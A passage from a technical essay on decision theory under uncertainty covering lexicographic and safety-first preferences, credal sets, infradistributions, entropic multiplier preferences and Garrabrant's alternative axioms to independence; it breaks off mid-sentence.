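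No real-valued utility, even a nonlinear one, can represent the order either. For each number s between 1 and 3, take two acts in K with f₁ + f₂ = s but different values of f₂. A real-valued utility would have to give the better act a higher number than the worse one, leaving a gap between them. The gaps for different values of s cannot overlap, because every act with a higher sum is better than every act with a lower sum. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers between 1 and 3. This is impossible, because those real numbers cannot be listed one after another as the fractions can.

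The problem does not arise with finitely many lotteries. The non-zero differences in u₁ then have a smallest size, so the agent can maximise u₁ + εu₂ with a positive ε small enough that εu₂ never outweighs a difference in u₁. On the curved menu there is no smallest non-zero difference, and no positive ε works.

### For and against continuity

The best defence of continuity is that people who claim to have lexicographic priorities rarely act on them, and would regret it if they did. Suppose an agent puts its survival first and everything else second. Almost everything it does slightly changes its chance of survival, so the second level would hardly ever affect its choices. It would give up any amount of comfort, money or company for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of death. Someone who crosses a street to pick up a £10 note places a very high but finite value on their life.

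The best criticism of continuity is that it lacks the kind of support independence has. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, recalls Savage's businessman, who would buy a property if the Republican candidate won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrat won. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result. This is a strong reason to satisfy independence. There is no similar argument for continuity, which Russell suspects may be only a convenient simplification. Finitely many choices also can't show that someone violates continuity, since some small ε would account for all of them.

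I find the criticism more convincing as a claim about rationality, and the defence more convincing as advice about what to put on the first level. A tie-breaker that settles exact ties does no harm, but giving absolute priority to something that every action affects does.

Russell also extends the businessman's reasoning to infinitely many possible events. A ticket that pays utility 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on has infinite expected utility, so an agent with unbounded utilities may value it above every prize it can pay. Whichever prize came up, the agent would rather have a fresh ticket. By the extended principle, it should then prefer a fresh ticket to the one it holds, but the two tickets are the same lottery. An agent that accepts the principle therefore can't have unbounded real utilities.

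Giving up continuity allows one prize to be infinitely better than another, but it still doesn't allow unbounded utilities. Russell proves that preferences satisfy the extended principle exactly when they have a bounded lexicographic utility. There can be no endless series of lotteries in which each is infinitely better than the one before.

With infinitely many outcomes, the list of expected utilities may also have to be infinite. Suppose the outcomes are numbered and the agent compares lotteries by the probability of outcome 1, breaks ties by the probability of outcome 2, and so on. This agent is never indifferent between two different lotteries, but any finite list of expected utilities would leave some pair tied, because two lotteries can differ in infinitely many independent ways.

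### What sets of probabilities lose

An agent that thinks the coin has an infinitesimal bias towards heads has a two-level preference. It compares gambles by their expected utility under a fair coin, and breaks ties by what they pay on heads. It assigns every gamble the same lower expectation as an agent that thinks the coin is fair, although only the first agent wants (1, −1). As Van Camp and Seidenfeld explain, a lower expectation determines which gambles are in the interior of the set an agent wants, but not which gambles on the boundary the agent wants.

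A set of distributions can recover some of these boundary preferences if it doesn't have to be closed. Suppose the agent wants exactly the gambles that pay a positive amount on heads and at least zero on tails, so it wants (1, 0) but not (0, 1). The set of all distributions that give heads a positive probability represents this agent, because a gamble has positive expected utility under all of them exactly when the agent wants it. Closing the set would add the distribution that makes tails certain, under which (1, 0) has an expected utility of zero, so the preference for (1, 0) would disappear.

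The general condition is even convexity. A set is evenly convex if it is an intersection of open half-spaces, the regions strictly on one side of a plane. For each probability distribution, the gambles with positive expected utility form one such region. Van Camp and Seidenfeld assume that at least one distribution gives a positive expected utility to every gamble the agent wants. They show that some set of distributions exactly represents the agent's preferences if and only if the wanted gambles form an evenly convex set. An equivalent condition is that the agent wants all the gambles on the non-exposed edges of its cone.

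If the wanted gambles don't meet this condition, we can find the smallest evenly convex set that contains them. Suppose a cone has a cross-section shaped like K, and the agent wants everything inside it plus the gamble at the midpoint of the upper right side. The earlier continuity condition adds the rest of that side except its two ends. Even convexity then adds the ends, because the only distribution that gives either of them zero expected utility also gives zero to the midpoint, which the agent wants. It adds nothing on the arcs, because each gamble there has its own distribution that gives it zero expected utility and gives every wanted gamble a positive expected utility.

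This procedure doesn't work for the biased coin. Only a fair coin fits the agent's other preferences, and it gives (1, −1) an expected utility of zero, so no distribution meets the starting assumption. To represent that agent exactly, we need a list of distributions used in order.

In *Lexicographic Choice Functions*, Van Camp, De Cooman and Miranda derive such lists from a condition on menus: adding mixtures of the available options never leads the agent to reject an option it would otherwise have accepted. An agent breaks this condition if it allows every distribution over two states and rejects an act only when another act is better under all of them. It rejects nothing from (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), but it rejects (1, 1) once the mixture (1.5, 1.5) is added. For choices based on comparing options in pairs, Van Camp and colleagues prove that the condition holds exactly when the agent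 uses a list of distributions in order and every state has positive probability under at least one of them. An agent also satisfies the condition if it holds several such lists and accepts any option that is best under at least one list.

### Putting safety first in repeated decisions

Shakerinava and colleagues apply Hausner's theorem to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. Each action leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually receives one number as a reward after each step. Shakerinava and colleagues ask what the rewards must look like if the agent's preferences over sequences of events satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but perhaps not continuity.

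They add a condition called memorylessness. After any event, either the agent's preferences about the future are the same as before, or the agent no longer cares what comes next. If a sequence starts with event e and continues with τ, its utility is then

u(eτ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where u and r are lists of numbers and Γ(e) is a matrix. The matrix is zero after an event that ends the agent's concern with the future. Otherwise it has positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it, so the future value of a higher criterion can affect a lower one but not the reverse.

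If sequences can be any length, the theorem needs a further assumption to guarantee a finite list. Suppose only one kind of event can occur, and the agent cares first about the probability that it never occurs, then about the probability that it occurs exactly once, and so on. These preferences meet all four conditions, but no finite list represents them, because they are the infinite example from above in another form.

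A more specific axiom avoids this problem by fixing the number of levels at two. One outcome is unsafe, and any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Preferences among safe lotteries satisfy continuity. The agent must then compare options first by their probability of safety, and by ordinary expected utility only if those probabilities are equal.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a one-hour route with a 1% chance of an accident or a ten-hour route with a 0.99% chance. If it compares routes by safety first and uses time only to break ties, it takes the ten-hour route. A robot that minimised hours plus λ times the chance of an accident would do the same only if λ were above 90,000. Whatever λ is, that robot would take the short route if the difference in risk were small enough.

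Engineers often set a limit on risk instead and minimise travel time within it. Suppose one route takes ten hours with no risk, another takes one hour with a 2% risk, and the limit is 1%. The short route is over the limit, but a fair coin toss between the routes has a 1% risk and takes 5.5 hours on average, so it is the best plan. This rule violates independence as well as continuity. Under independence, an agent that prefers the long route to the short one must also prefer the long route to a coin toss between them, but this agent prefers the coin toss.

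For finite problems, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a lexicographic agent never needs to randomise, because a fixed rule with one action for each state is optimal from every starting state, as with a single reward. Such a rule may not exist when there is a limit on risk. Their proof assumes that the agent discounts future rewards at every level, but their two-level safety model does not discount the probability of an accident. They suggest the lexicographic approach for tasks such as keeping an AI system inside a restricted environment, but accept that goals which cannot be traded off may be uncommon.

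### Beliefs about events with zero probability

Some ties arise because an agent gives an event zero probability and so ignores what its plans prescribe for that event. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2026) gives the example of a car maker in the early 2000s that could research battery vehicles or fuel-cell vehicles. The firm is virtually certain that neither technology will work, so it assigns a prior probability of zero to the success of each. It still has definite beliefs about what else would be true if one of them did work.

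If the research has any net cost, the firm refuses, however large the possible profit. If a subsidy covers the full cost, the firm prefers doing the research to doing nothing. An agent that maximised expected utility with the same prior would be indifferent in the second case.

To compare two plans, the firm considers sequences of priors that give positive probability to every event it might observe. Along each sequence, the conditional probabilities must converge to the firm's own conditional beliefs. The firm prefers plan f to plan g if f eventually has the higher expected utility along every such sequence. In the earlier example of (1, 1) and (1, 5), an agent certain of state 1 would now choose (1, 5), provided that it might observe state 2.

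These preferences can be incomplete. Suppose the firm believes that at most one of the two technologies works. One sequence gives batteries a probability of 1/(k + 1) and fuel cells 1/(k + 1)² as k grows, and another swaps the two. The firm can't rank a profit of 1 from fuel cells against a profit of 1, or even 2, from batteries. It isn't indifferent, because indifference in both comparisons would make it indifferent between a profit of 1 and a profit of 2 from batteries.

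Different conditional beliefs can determine the choice. Suppose the firm thinks that if batteries work, fuel cells have an even chance of working, and that if fuel cells work, batteries certainly do. Then batteries are twice as likely to work as fuel cells in the limit, although both have zero prior probability. The firm therefore chooses batteries when the profits are equal.

Siniscalchi proves that these preferences depart from expected utility as little as possible while still revealing the agent's beliefs after every event it might observe. They keep independence but give up completeness and restrict continuity. They aren't always lexicographic. Suppose three states have probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The acts (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) then both have zero expected utility. If the true probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 − ε and ε, both acts are worth ε, so the agent can't rank them. A lexicographic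 agent that treated the first two states as equally likely at every level, and gave the third state some weight at a lower level, would choose (0, 0, 1). Siniscalchi's agent also allows for slight errors in the positive probabilities. It therefore avoids ties that come from ignoring unlikely events, but it may be left with several plans it can't compare.

### A second criterion for the maximin rule

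The maximin rule can use a second criterion in the same way. Suppose the agent first maximises the lower expectation over C, then breaks ties by expected utility under a single prior q that gives every state positive probability. If C contains the distribution that makes state 1 certain, (1, 1) and (1, 5) have the same lower expectation, and the agent chooses (1, 5) for its higher expected utility under q. The agent never chooses an act that another act on the menu weakly dominates, because the dominating act has at least as high a lower expectation and a strictly higher expected utility under q.

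When the tie covers a wide range of acts, the final choice depends heavily on the second criterion. With A = (3, 1), B = (1, 3), their mixtures and p between 0.5 and 0.6, every act from (2, 2) to (3, 1) is a maximin act. Breaking the tie with q = 0.55 selects (3, 1), while choosing the act whose smallest entry is largest selects (2, 2). With q = 0.5 the tie remains, because all these acts are worth 2 under that prior.

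If one linear criterion leaves a tie, adding more will break it. The maximin acts in a compact convex menu form a compact convex set, so by the argument about faces, the agent needs at most as many linear criteria as that set has dimensions. Its final choice is an extreme point of the set of maximin acts, but not necessarily of the menu, as (2, 2) shows.

On the curved menu, this lets the agent choose the corner. When p runs from 0.4 to 0.5, the maximin acts are those from (1, 3) to (2, 2), and q = 0.45 selects (1, 3). But the second criterion has no influence if the upper end of the interval rises to 0.51, where the only maximin act is (2, 2), or falls to 0.49, where the only one is (0.980, 3.020).

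The combined rule satisfies all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions except continuity. It is complete, transitive and monotone. Blending two acts with the same constant act preserves their order at both levels, so certainty independence holds. If two acts tie at both levels, a blend of them has at least the same lower expectation and exactly the same expected utility under q, so uncertainty aversion holds too. Continuity fails, for example, when C contains every distribution. The agent then prefers (1, 5) to (1, 1), and (1, 1) to (0, 0). But blending (1, 5) with (0, 0), with a weight of a < 1 on (1, 5), gives the act (a, 5a), which has a lower expectation of only a. The agent therefore prefers (1, 1) to every such blend, even when a is 0.999.

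## Adding a penalty to each probability: a continuous rule with one best choice

The lexicographic rules reach (1, 3) on the curved menu by giving up continuity. An agent that keeps continuity can also choose (1, 3), if it ranks acts by

h(f) = min(f₁ + 2, f₂).

This gives (1, 3) a value of 3. Any act with a value of at least 3 must have f₁ ≥ 1 and f₂ ≥ 3, so its entries sum to at least 4. No act in K has a sum above 4, so (1, 3) is the only act in K with a value of at least 3. The rule is continuous because a small change in an act's entries makes only a small change in h.

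As we saw earlier, no credal set makes (1, 3) the only best act on this menu. The added 2 makes the difference. If p is the probability of state 1, we can rewrite the rule as

h(f) = min over p of pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂ + 2p.

Murphy can still choose any distribution, but choosing probability p now adds 2p to the agent's expected utility. Before this addition, (1, 3) has expected utility 3 − 2p, so its total is 3 whatever Murphy picks.

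### From credal sets to infradistributions

Kosoy and Appel's infradistributions build such payments into the agent's uncertainty. An infradistribution is a set H of pairs (m, b). The measure m gives each state a weight of zero or more, and the weights don't have to sum to 1. The constant b is a number, also zero or more. The value of an act is

h(f) = min over (m, b) in H of m·f + b.

With finitely many states, H has to meet four conditions:

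- H is closed and convex.
- If H contains (m, b), it also contains (m, b′) for every b′ above b. These extra pairs never lower the minimum, and including them ensures that two different sets never give every act the same value.
- The total weight of the measures in H has an upper limit.
- The smallest b in H is 0, and the smallest sum of b and the total weight of m is 1.

The last condition, normalisation, requires that h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 stands for the act that yields 0 in every state and 1 for the act that yields 1 in every state. If a set meets the other conditions but not this one, we can normalise it without changing how the agent ranks acts, unless h(0) = h(1). We subtract h(0) from every constant and then divide all the weights and constants by h(1) − h(0).

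The function h is another way to describe an infradistribution. It is concave and monotone, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, and it never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the largest change in an act's entries. Conversely, every function with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution. This correspondence is called Legendre–Fenchel duality.

One direction is easy to prove. Each pair gives a linear function of f plus a constant, and this sum never decreases when an entry of f increases. The minimum of these functions is therefore concave and monotone, and the bound on total weight limits how fast it can change.

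The other direction follows the argument that led from Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms to a credal set. Each act again has a plane that touches the graph of h from above, but the plane's height at an act z is now m·z + b, where b can be positive. It can't be negative, because b is the plane's height at 0, which is at least h(0) = 0. H contains every pair (m, b) whose plane lies on or above the graph, and the argument that showed C is unique also shows that H is unique.

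An infradistribution is crisp if h also has the two properties that certainty independence provides. Adding k to every entry of an act adds k to its value, and multiplying every entry by a positive number multiplies the value by that number. The first property makes the weights of each touching plane sum to 1, and the second makes b zero. A crisp infradistribution is therefore equivalent to a credal set, since only the pairs (p, 0) with p in C matter.

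If h has the first property but not necessarily the second, we can write it as

h(f) = min over p of p·f + c(p),

where c(p) is the smallest constant paired with the distribution p, or infinity if there is none. I will call c(p) the penalty on p. In the opening example it is 2p. For a credal set, it is 0 inside C and infinite outside. (Constants also serve as a record of what the agent would have received on branches that its observations have ruled out, which matters for updating.)

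### Singling out any Pareto optimum

The opening rule has a version for every Pareto optimum x, on any menu and with any finite number of states. Let max x be the largest entry of x, and let

h(f) = min over s of (f_s − x_s) + max x.

This is an infradistribution. The constant for state s is max x − x_s, which is never negative. At the act 0, the minimum is −max x, so h(0) = 0. Adding 1 to every entry adds 1 to h, so h(1) = 1. With x = (1, 3), the constants are 2 and 0, as before.

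The value of x is max x. Any act f with at least that value has f_s ≥ x_s in every state. Since x is a Pareto optimum, no other act on the menu satisfies this, so x is the only best act. The menu doesn't have to be convex.

If some act on the menu gives at least as much as an act x in every state and more in at least one, monotonicity makes it at least as good as x under every infradistribution, so x is never the only best act. The acts that some infradistribution makes uniquely best are therefore exactly the Pareto optima. They include (2, 2) on the curved menu, which no list of linear criteria could single out.

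The result is less useful as advice, because one has to know x to write down the rule. Wei Dai raised a similar objection to weighted sums. But x can also be what the agent's current policy already gives. In the discussion of the fungibility theorem, no weighted sum guaranteed an improvement on a policy that gave (1.9, 1.9). With x = (1.9, 1.9), the agent moves to (2, 2) and gains 0.1 of each value. From (1.5, 2.3), it moves to (1.6, 2.4). On some menus options tie, but each of them gives at least as much of every value as the current policy.

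The constants are also harder to interpret than a credal set. A credal set C guarantees an expected utility of at least h(f) if the true distribution is in C. Penalties give a graded version of this guarantee. If the true distribution is p, then p·f + c(p) is at least h(f), so the agent's expected utility is at least h(f) − c(p), which is close to h(f) when the penalty is small. The penalties that pick out a chosen x still give this guarantee, but the evidence need not support those particular numbers.

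### A penalty based on entropy

A more principled choice starts from a best estimate q and makes the penalty grow as p moves away from it. Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

KL(p‖q) = the sum over states of p_s log(p_s/q_s).

Let q give every state positive probability, and let the penalty be θ·KL(p‖q) for some positive number θ. This penalty is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed this rule, known as multiplier preferences, in 2001 for agents that worry their model of the economy may be wrong.

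The minimum has a simple formula. Let Z be the expected value of exp(−f/θ) under q, and let p* be the distribution that gives state s probability q_s exp(−f_s/θ)/Z. Substituting p* into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every p,

p·f + θ·KL(p‖q) = θ·KL(p‖p*) − θ log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it is smallest at p = p*, where it is zero. So

h(f) = −θ log E_q[exp(−f/θ)].

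On a compact convex menu, this rule always has exactly one best act. Maximising h is the same as minimising the sum over states of q_s exp(−f_s/θ). This sum is continuous, so it has a minimum on a compact menu. Suppose two different acts f and g both attained it. The exponential is strictly convex, so in any state where f and g differ, the exponential term for their even mixture is smaller than the average of the terms for f and g. Every q_s is positive, so the mixture has a smaller sum than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

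The proof uses the fact that an even mixture of two different acts with equal values is always better than either act. It doesn't require h to be strictly concave, and h is not strictly concave, because adding a constant to every entry of an act adds the same constant to h, which makes h linear in that direction. If the menu doesn't include mixtures, ties can remain. For example, if the menu contains only A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3), and q is (0.5, 0.5), both acts have the same value.

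For A, B and their mixtures, take q = (0.6, 0.4) and θ = 1. Every mixture has the form (2 + x, 2 − x), with x between −1 and 1, so the agent minimises

0.6 exp(−x) + 0.4 exp(x).

The derivative is zero when exp(2x) = 1.5, so x is half of log 1.5, or about 0.203, and the best act is about (2.20, 1.80). A has the highest expected utility under q, at 2.2. Under the entropic rule, A is worth only 1.73, while (2, 2) is worth 2 and the best act is worth 2.0204.

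In general, x is θ/2 times log 1.5, up to the limit of 1.

| θ | Best mixture | Its expected utility under q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.02, 1.98) | 2.004 |
| 1 | (2.20, 1.80) | 2.041 |
| 3 | (2.61, 1.39) | 2.122 |
| 4.94 or more | (3, 1) | 2.2 |

As θ grows, the rule approaches expected utility under q. As θ shrinks, an act's value approaches its smallest entry.

Hansen and Sargent also studied a version with a hard limit, which takes the worst case over all distributions whose relative entropy from q is at most η. These distributions form a credal set, so the rule can leave ties. In the example, p = 0.5 has a relative entropy of about 0.0204 from q. If η is below this value, every distribution in the set makes state 1 more likely than state 2, and the agent picks (3, 1). If η is above it, the agent picks (2, 2). If η equals it, these two acts and every act between them tie. With the penalty,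 the choice moves gradually from one act to the other instead of jumping.

The entropic rule can also single out the corner of the curved menu, (1, 3). The menu's edge there trades the two entries one for one, so the sum that the agent minimises must fall equally fast as either entry increases. With θ = 1, this requires q₁/q₂ = exp(−2), so q is about (0.12, 0.88). The same calculation works for any act that is best under some prior that gives every state positive probability. It fails at the top of the first disc, (0, 3.41), which is a Pareto optimum but is best only if state 2 is certain. The entropic rule always gives state 1 some weight, so it chooses a point a little further along the arc, while the rule built from the smallest difference can choose the top itself.

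### Variational preferences

In *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences* (2006), Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini found the axioms behind rules that minimise p·f + c(p). They kept all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except certainty independence, which they weakened. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) compares the two versions. Suppose an agent prefers f to g after blending both with the same constant act. Certainty independence requires the agent to keep that preference if we change the constant act, the weight on it, or both. Weak certainty independence requires this only if we change the constant act and keep the weights the same.

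The theorem is that preferences satisfy the weaker list exactly when some utility function u and some penalty c represent them. The penalty must be convex and have a minimum of 0, and its value at a limit of distributions can't exceed the limit of their penalties. These are the convexity, normalisation and closure conditions for an infradistribution in which every distribution has total weight 1. Economists and infra-Bayesians therefore arrived at the same objects, except that infra-Bayesians also allow total weights other than 1.

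The weaker axiom lets an agent's ranking depend on how much is at stake. With q = (0.6, 0.4) and θ = 1, the agent prefers (2, 2) to A = (3, 1). Blending both options with (2, 2), with a weight of 0.8 on (2, 2), leaves the first unchanged and turns A into (2.2, 1.8). The agent now prefers (2.2, 1.8) to (2, 2), a reversal that certainty independence forbids.

An agent's ranking still can't depend on how well off it is, because changing the constant act adds the same amount to the utility of both options in every state, and so to both values of h. In *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, Xue (2012) studies a larger class in which an agent may become more willing to bear uncertainty as it gets richer. Variational preferences are the members of that class whose aversion to uncertainty stays constant.

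Laeven and Stadje (2024) explain in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* that the maximin rule treats every distribution in the credal set C as equally plausible, while a penalty can give each distribution its own degree of plausibility. Entropy is one of many possible penalties. *Variational representation of preferences under ambiguity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2004), an earlier version of the theory, also derives the mean–variance preferences that Harry Markowitz and James Tobin used in finance, which subtract a penalty for variance from the expected payoff.

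An agent's choices determine its penalty completely only if its utilities lack an upper limit, a lower limit, or both. Suppose every utility lies between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises expected utility with p = 0.5. We could represent this agent with an infinite penalty on every other distribution. A penalty of |p − 0.5| gives the same values, because moving p away from 0.5 can lower expected utility by at most |p − 0.5|. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that there is always a smallest and a largest penalty that fit the agent's choices, and that every convex penalty between them also fits if it meets the closure condition.

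### Staking all, nothing or something in between

Suppose an agent has a sure amount of money w, its utility is linear in money, and someone offers it one bet. The act z gives the bet's gain or loss in each state per unit staked. For example, a bet on state 1 at even odds has z = (1, −1). If the agent stakes k, it holds the act w + kz.

A crisp agent can always do best by staking either everything it is allowed to or nothing. Its values rise by w when we add w to every entry, and scale with k, so

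h(w + kz) = w + k·h(z).

This is a straight line in k, so the largest stake is best if h(z) is positive, staking nothing is best if it is negative, and all stakes tie if it is zero. With p between 0.55 and 0.7, a bet on state 1 at even odds has a worst-case expected value of 0.1 per unit, so the agent stakes everything. With p between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet on either state has a worst-case expected value of −0.2 per unit, so the agent refuses both.

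An agent with one prior and linear utility does the same. But this result depends on the agent starting with a sure amount. If it already holds an act that yields more in one state than the other, a crisp agent may want to hedge. For example, with p from 0.3 to 0.45, an agent that held (0, 3) would exchange only 60% of it for (3, 1).

Each mixture of A and B can also be described as a bet: the agent has a sure 2 and can stake up to 1 on either state at even odds. The entropic agent with q = (0.6, 0.4) and θ = 1 stakes about 0.20 on state 1. It prefers any stake on state 1 below about 0.41 to no bet, and prefers no bet to any larger stake.

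Constants change the answer because they stay the same while the stake grows. When the stake is tiny, Murphy gains almost nothing by moving p away from q but still incurs the penalty, so the minimising distribution stays close to q and the bet looks worth almost its full 0.2 per unit. With a larger stake, the same move away from q does more damage for the same penalty, so each extra unit staked is worth less than the one before. The rule min(f₁ + 2, f₂) behaves similarly. An agent that has a sure 2 and can stake any part of it on state 2 at even odds stakes exactly 1.

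Measures whose weights don't sum to 1 can have the same effect even with no constants. For example, the measures (3, 0) and (0, 1) generate an infradistribution with h(f) = min(3f₁, f₂). An agent that has 0.5 and stakes k on state 2 at even odds gets the smaller of 3(0.5 − k) and 0.5 + k, which is highest at k = 0.25, where it equals 0.75. Multiplying every entry of f by a positive number still multiplies h by that number, but adding a sure amount to every entry doesn't always add that amount to h.

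### What singles out entropy

Relative entropy looks like a choice made for convenience. Maccheroni and colleagues thought so, and doubted that any meaningful axioms would separate the entropic rule from other variational preferences. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, found that three of Savage's axioms do it:

- If two acts agree outside some event, what they yield there doesn't affect which one the agent prefers. This is the sure-thing principle.
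- Which of two events an agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes, provided that winning is better than losing.
- If f ≻ g, we can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unimportant that replacing either act's result on one of them with any given lottery leaves the preference as it was.

A variational preference satisfies these three axioms exactly when it is a multiplier preference. The third axiom requires infinitely many states, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the two-state examples, although the formula works for them.

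The axioms explain why the exponential appears. The sure-thing principle leads to a rule that applies some curve φ to the utility in each state and averages the results under q. Weak certainty independence requires the ranking of acts to stay the same when we add the same constant to every utility. Among increasing continuous curves, only straight lines and exponentials preserve the ranking for all acts. Uncertainty aversion leaves only straight lines, which give expected utility, and exponentials that flatten as utility rises.

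Ellsberg's subjects broke the sure-thing principle, which limits what the entropic rule can explain. If we treat the colours in Ellsberg's urn as the states, the agent ranks the four bets by their chances of winning under q, so no θ gives the usual choices. To get them, we have to treat the possible contents of the urn as the states and each bet as a lottery whose odds are known once the contents are fixed. Suppose there are either no black balls or 60, each with probability 1/2 under q, and θ = 1. Then a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black 0.28, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 0.61.

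### What the choice of θ rests on

Strzalecki interprets θ as the agent's trust in q. But if no bet has known odds, we can't tell from an agent's choices whether it distrusts q or is risk-averse in the ordinary sense. For example, one agent has utility x for x dollars and θ = 1, while another has utility −exp(−x) and trusts q completely. Both rank every act that pays a definite sum in each state by the average of −exp(−x) under q, so they make the same choices.

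Bets with known odds tell them apart. Strzalecki uses two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. If the prize has utility 1, a bet on red from the first urn is worth 0.5 whatever θ is. Someone who is indifferent between the two colours in the second urn has q = (0.5, 0.5), and values a bet on either at

−θ log(0.5 + 0.5 exp(−1/θ)).

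This is 0.38 when θ = 1 and about 0.45 when θ = 2.5. So if someone values the ambiguous bet at 0.45, we can infer that θ is about 2.5. The value of θ depends on the units of utility. If the prize has utility 100 instead of 1, θ becomes 250, because the penalty has to be scaled by the same factor.

This method measures how cautious someone is, not how cautious they should be. Strzalecki also mentions a method developed by Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, based on how easily data could distinguish q from the distribution that gives an act its lowest total. For A with q = (0.6, 0.4), that distribution gives state 1 a probability of about 0.50 when θ = 5 and 0.17 when θ = 1. Suppose a statistician has ten independent observations and picks whichever of the two distributions makes them more likely. If both distributions are equally likely to be the true one, the statistician is wrong about 37%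 of the time with θ = 5 and about 6% of the time with θ = 1. An agent that estimated q from ten observations therefore has a reason to guard against the true probability of state 1 being 0.50, but if it were 0.17, the agent would probably have noticed from the data.

This gives θ some basis in evidence, although someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable, and that rate varies with the act. Uniqueness does not help with this decision, because every positive θ leaves exactly one best act on a compact convex menu. For the mixtures of A and B, that act can be anywhere from just beside (2, 2) to (3, 1), depending on θ.

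## Preferring mixtures of lotteries: giving up independence

In the problems so far, the agent knew what each outcome was worth but not how likely it was. The reverse can also happen. Suppose a council can restore a wetland or plant a forest. It knows what each project would achieve but is unsure how to value the results. Under one utility function, v₁, the wetland is worth 1 and the forest 0. Under another, v₂, these values are swapped. A cautious council might rank lotteries by the lower of their two expected utilities. Choosing either project for certain then scores 0, and a fair coin toss between them scores 1/2.

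This is the maximin rule again, with utility functions in place of states. A lottery that gives the wetland with probability q corresponds to the act (q, 1 − q), and the council allows every distribution over the two entries. The rule breaks independence here, as it does for the bets on black and yellow, because the two projects hedge each other.

Independence rules out any taste for randomising, because it implies that if L ~ M, every mixture of L and M is exactly as good as either (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2009, *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*). Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho reviewed nine studies of this implication and added their own experiments. Cerreia-Vioglio reports that people consistently violated it in almost all of the twenty experiments. But most of the violations fit a preference for mixtures in only half of them, so the evidence against independence is stronger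 than the evidence that people generally like to randomise.

### Garrabrant's five axioms

Scott Garrabrant, who works on AI alignment, rejects independence. His post *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* defends agents that sometimes strictly prefer a lottery to every sure outcome, as the council does. An agent that satisfies the VNM axioms never has such a preference. In *Concave Utility Question*, Garrabrant asked what could take the place of independence, and proposed five axioms for lotteries over finitely many outcomes:

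- A1: completeness.
- A2: transitivity.
- A3: if L ≽ M ≽ N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- A4: if L ≽ M, then every mixture of L and M is at least as good as M.
- A5: if M ≽ pL + (1−p)M for some p above 0, then M ≽ L.

A3 is a form of continuity. A4 allows a mixture to be better than both lotteries in it, but never worse than the worse one. A5 is easier to read in reverse: if L ≻ M, then replacing any part of M with L is an improvement. Independence implies both A4 and A5.

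Garrabrant hoped that these axioms would guarantee a continuous, concave utility function on lotteries. Concavity means that a mixture's utility is at least the average of the utilities of the lotteries in it, weighted by their probabilities in the mixture.

Alex Mennen replied with the example of an agent that ranks getting one particular outcome for certain below every other lottery and is indifferent among the rest. This agent satisfies all five axioms, but its utility function has to jump at that outcome. A function with such a jump can still be concave, so Garrabrant asked the question again without requiring continuity.

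### What the axioms guarantee

In the same discussion, Sam Eisenstat proved that A1 to A4 guarantee a quasi-concave utility function. Quasi-concavity is weaker than concavity because it requires only that a mixture of two lotteries be worth at least as much as the less valuable one.

The proof begins by finding a worst lottery and a best one. By A4, a mixture of several lotteries is at least as good as the worst of them. Every lottery is a mixture of sure outcomes, so the worst sure outcome is also a worst lottery.

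Finding a best lottery takes more work because values can jump, as in Mennen's example. Each lottery has a set of lotteries that are at least as good as it, and by completeness these sets are nested. Since the set of all lotteries is compact, there is a lottery B such that, for each of these sets, B is either a member or a limit of members. If a lottery A′ beats a lottery A, then some sequence of lotteries C₁, C₂, …, all at least as good as A′, converges to B. We have to show that B is at least as good as A.

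We choose a few of the C's that span the same space as the whole sequence, and let D be their average. By A4, every mixture of the chosen lotteries is at least as good as A′, and these mixtures include everything in that space close enough to D. Next, we take a C very near B. Some lottery F near D differs from D in the opposite direction to the small gap between C and B, so we can mix C and F to cancel the two differences. The mixture lies on the segment from B to D, close to B, and by A4 it is at least as good as A′. Repeating this with later and later C's shows that every lottery on the segment, except perhaps B, is at least as good as A′. If B were worse than A, then by A3 some lottery on the segment would be exactly as good as A, but none is. So B is at least as good as A. If some lottery is unbeaten, it is a best one. Otherwise, the argument applies with every lottery in the role of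 A, so B is a best one.

Let W be a worst lottery and T a best one. Lotteries never get worse along the segment from W to T. If an earlier lottery were better than a later one, the later one would be a mixture of the earlier one and T but worse than both, contrary to A4. By A3, every lottery L is exactly as good as some point on the segment. The points that match L form an interval, and Eisenstat defines u(L) as the position of its midpoint, measured as a fraction of the distance from W to T. This function ranks all lotteries correctly, and A4 makes it quasi-concave.

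Without A4 there may be no utility function. Suppose there are two outcomes, and an agent is indifferent between two lotteries whenever their probabilities for the first outcome differ by a rational number. It ranks the classes of equally good lotteries in an order where every nonempty collection of classes has a lowest member. A1 and A2 hold. A3 also holds because every class has members between any two different lotteries. But each class below the top has a next class above it, so a utility function would need a separate gap between values for each of these classes. As with the lexicographic order on the curved menu, there are too many classes for each to have its own gap.

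### Why the utility function may not be concave

Garrabrant answered the question about concavity with a counterexample. There are two outcomes, so a lottery is a number x from 0 to 1, the probability of the first outcome. The agent ranks lotteries by

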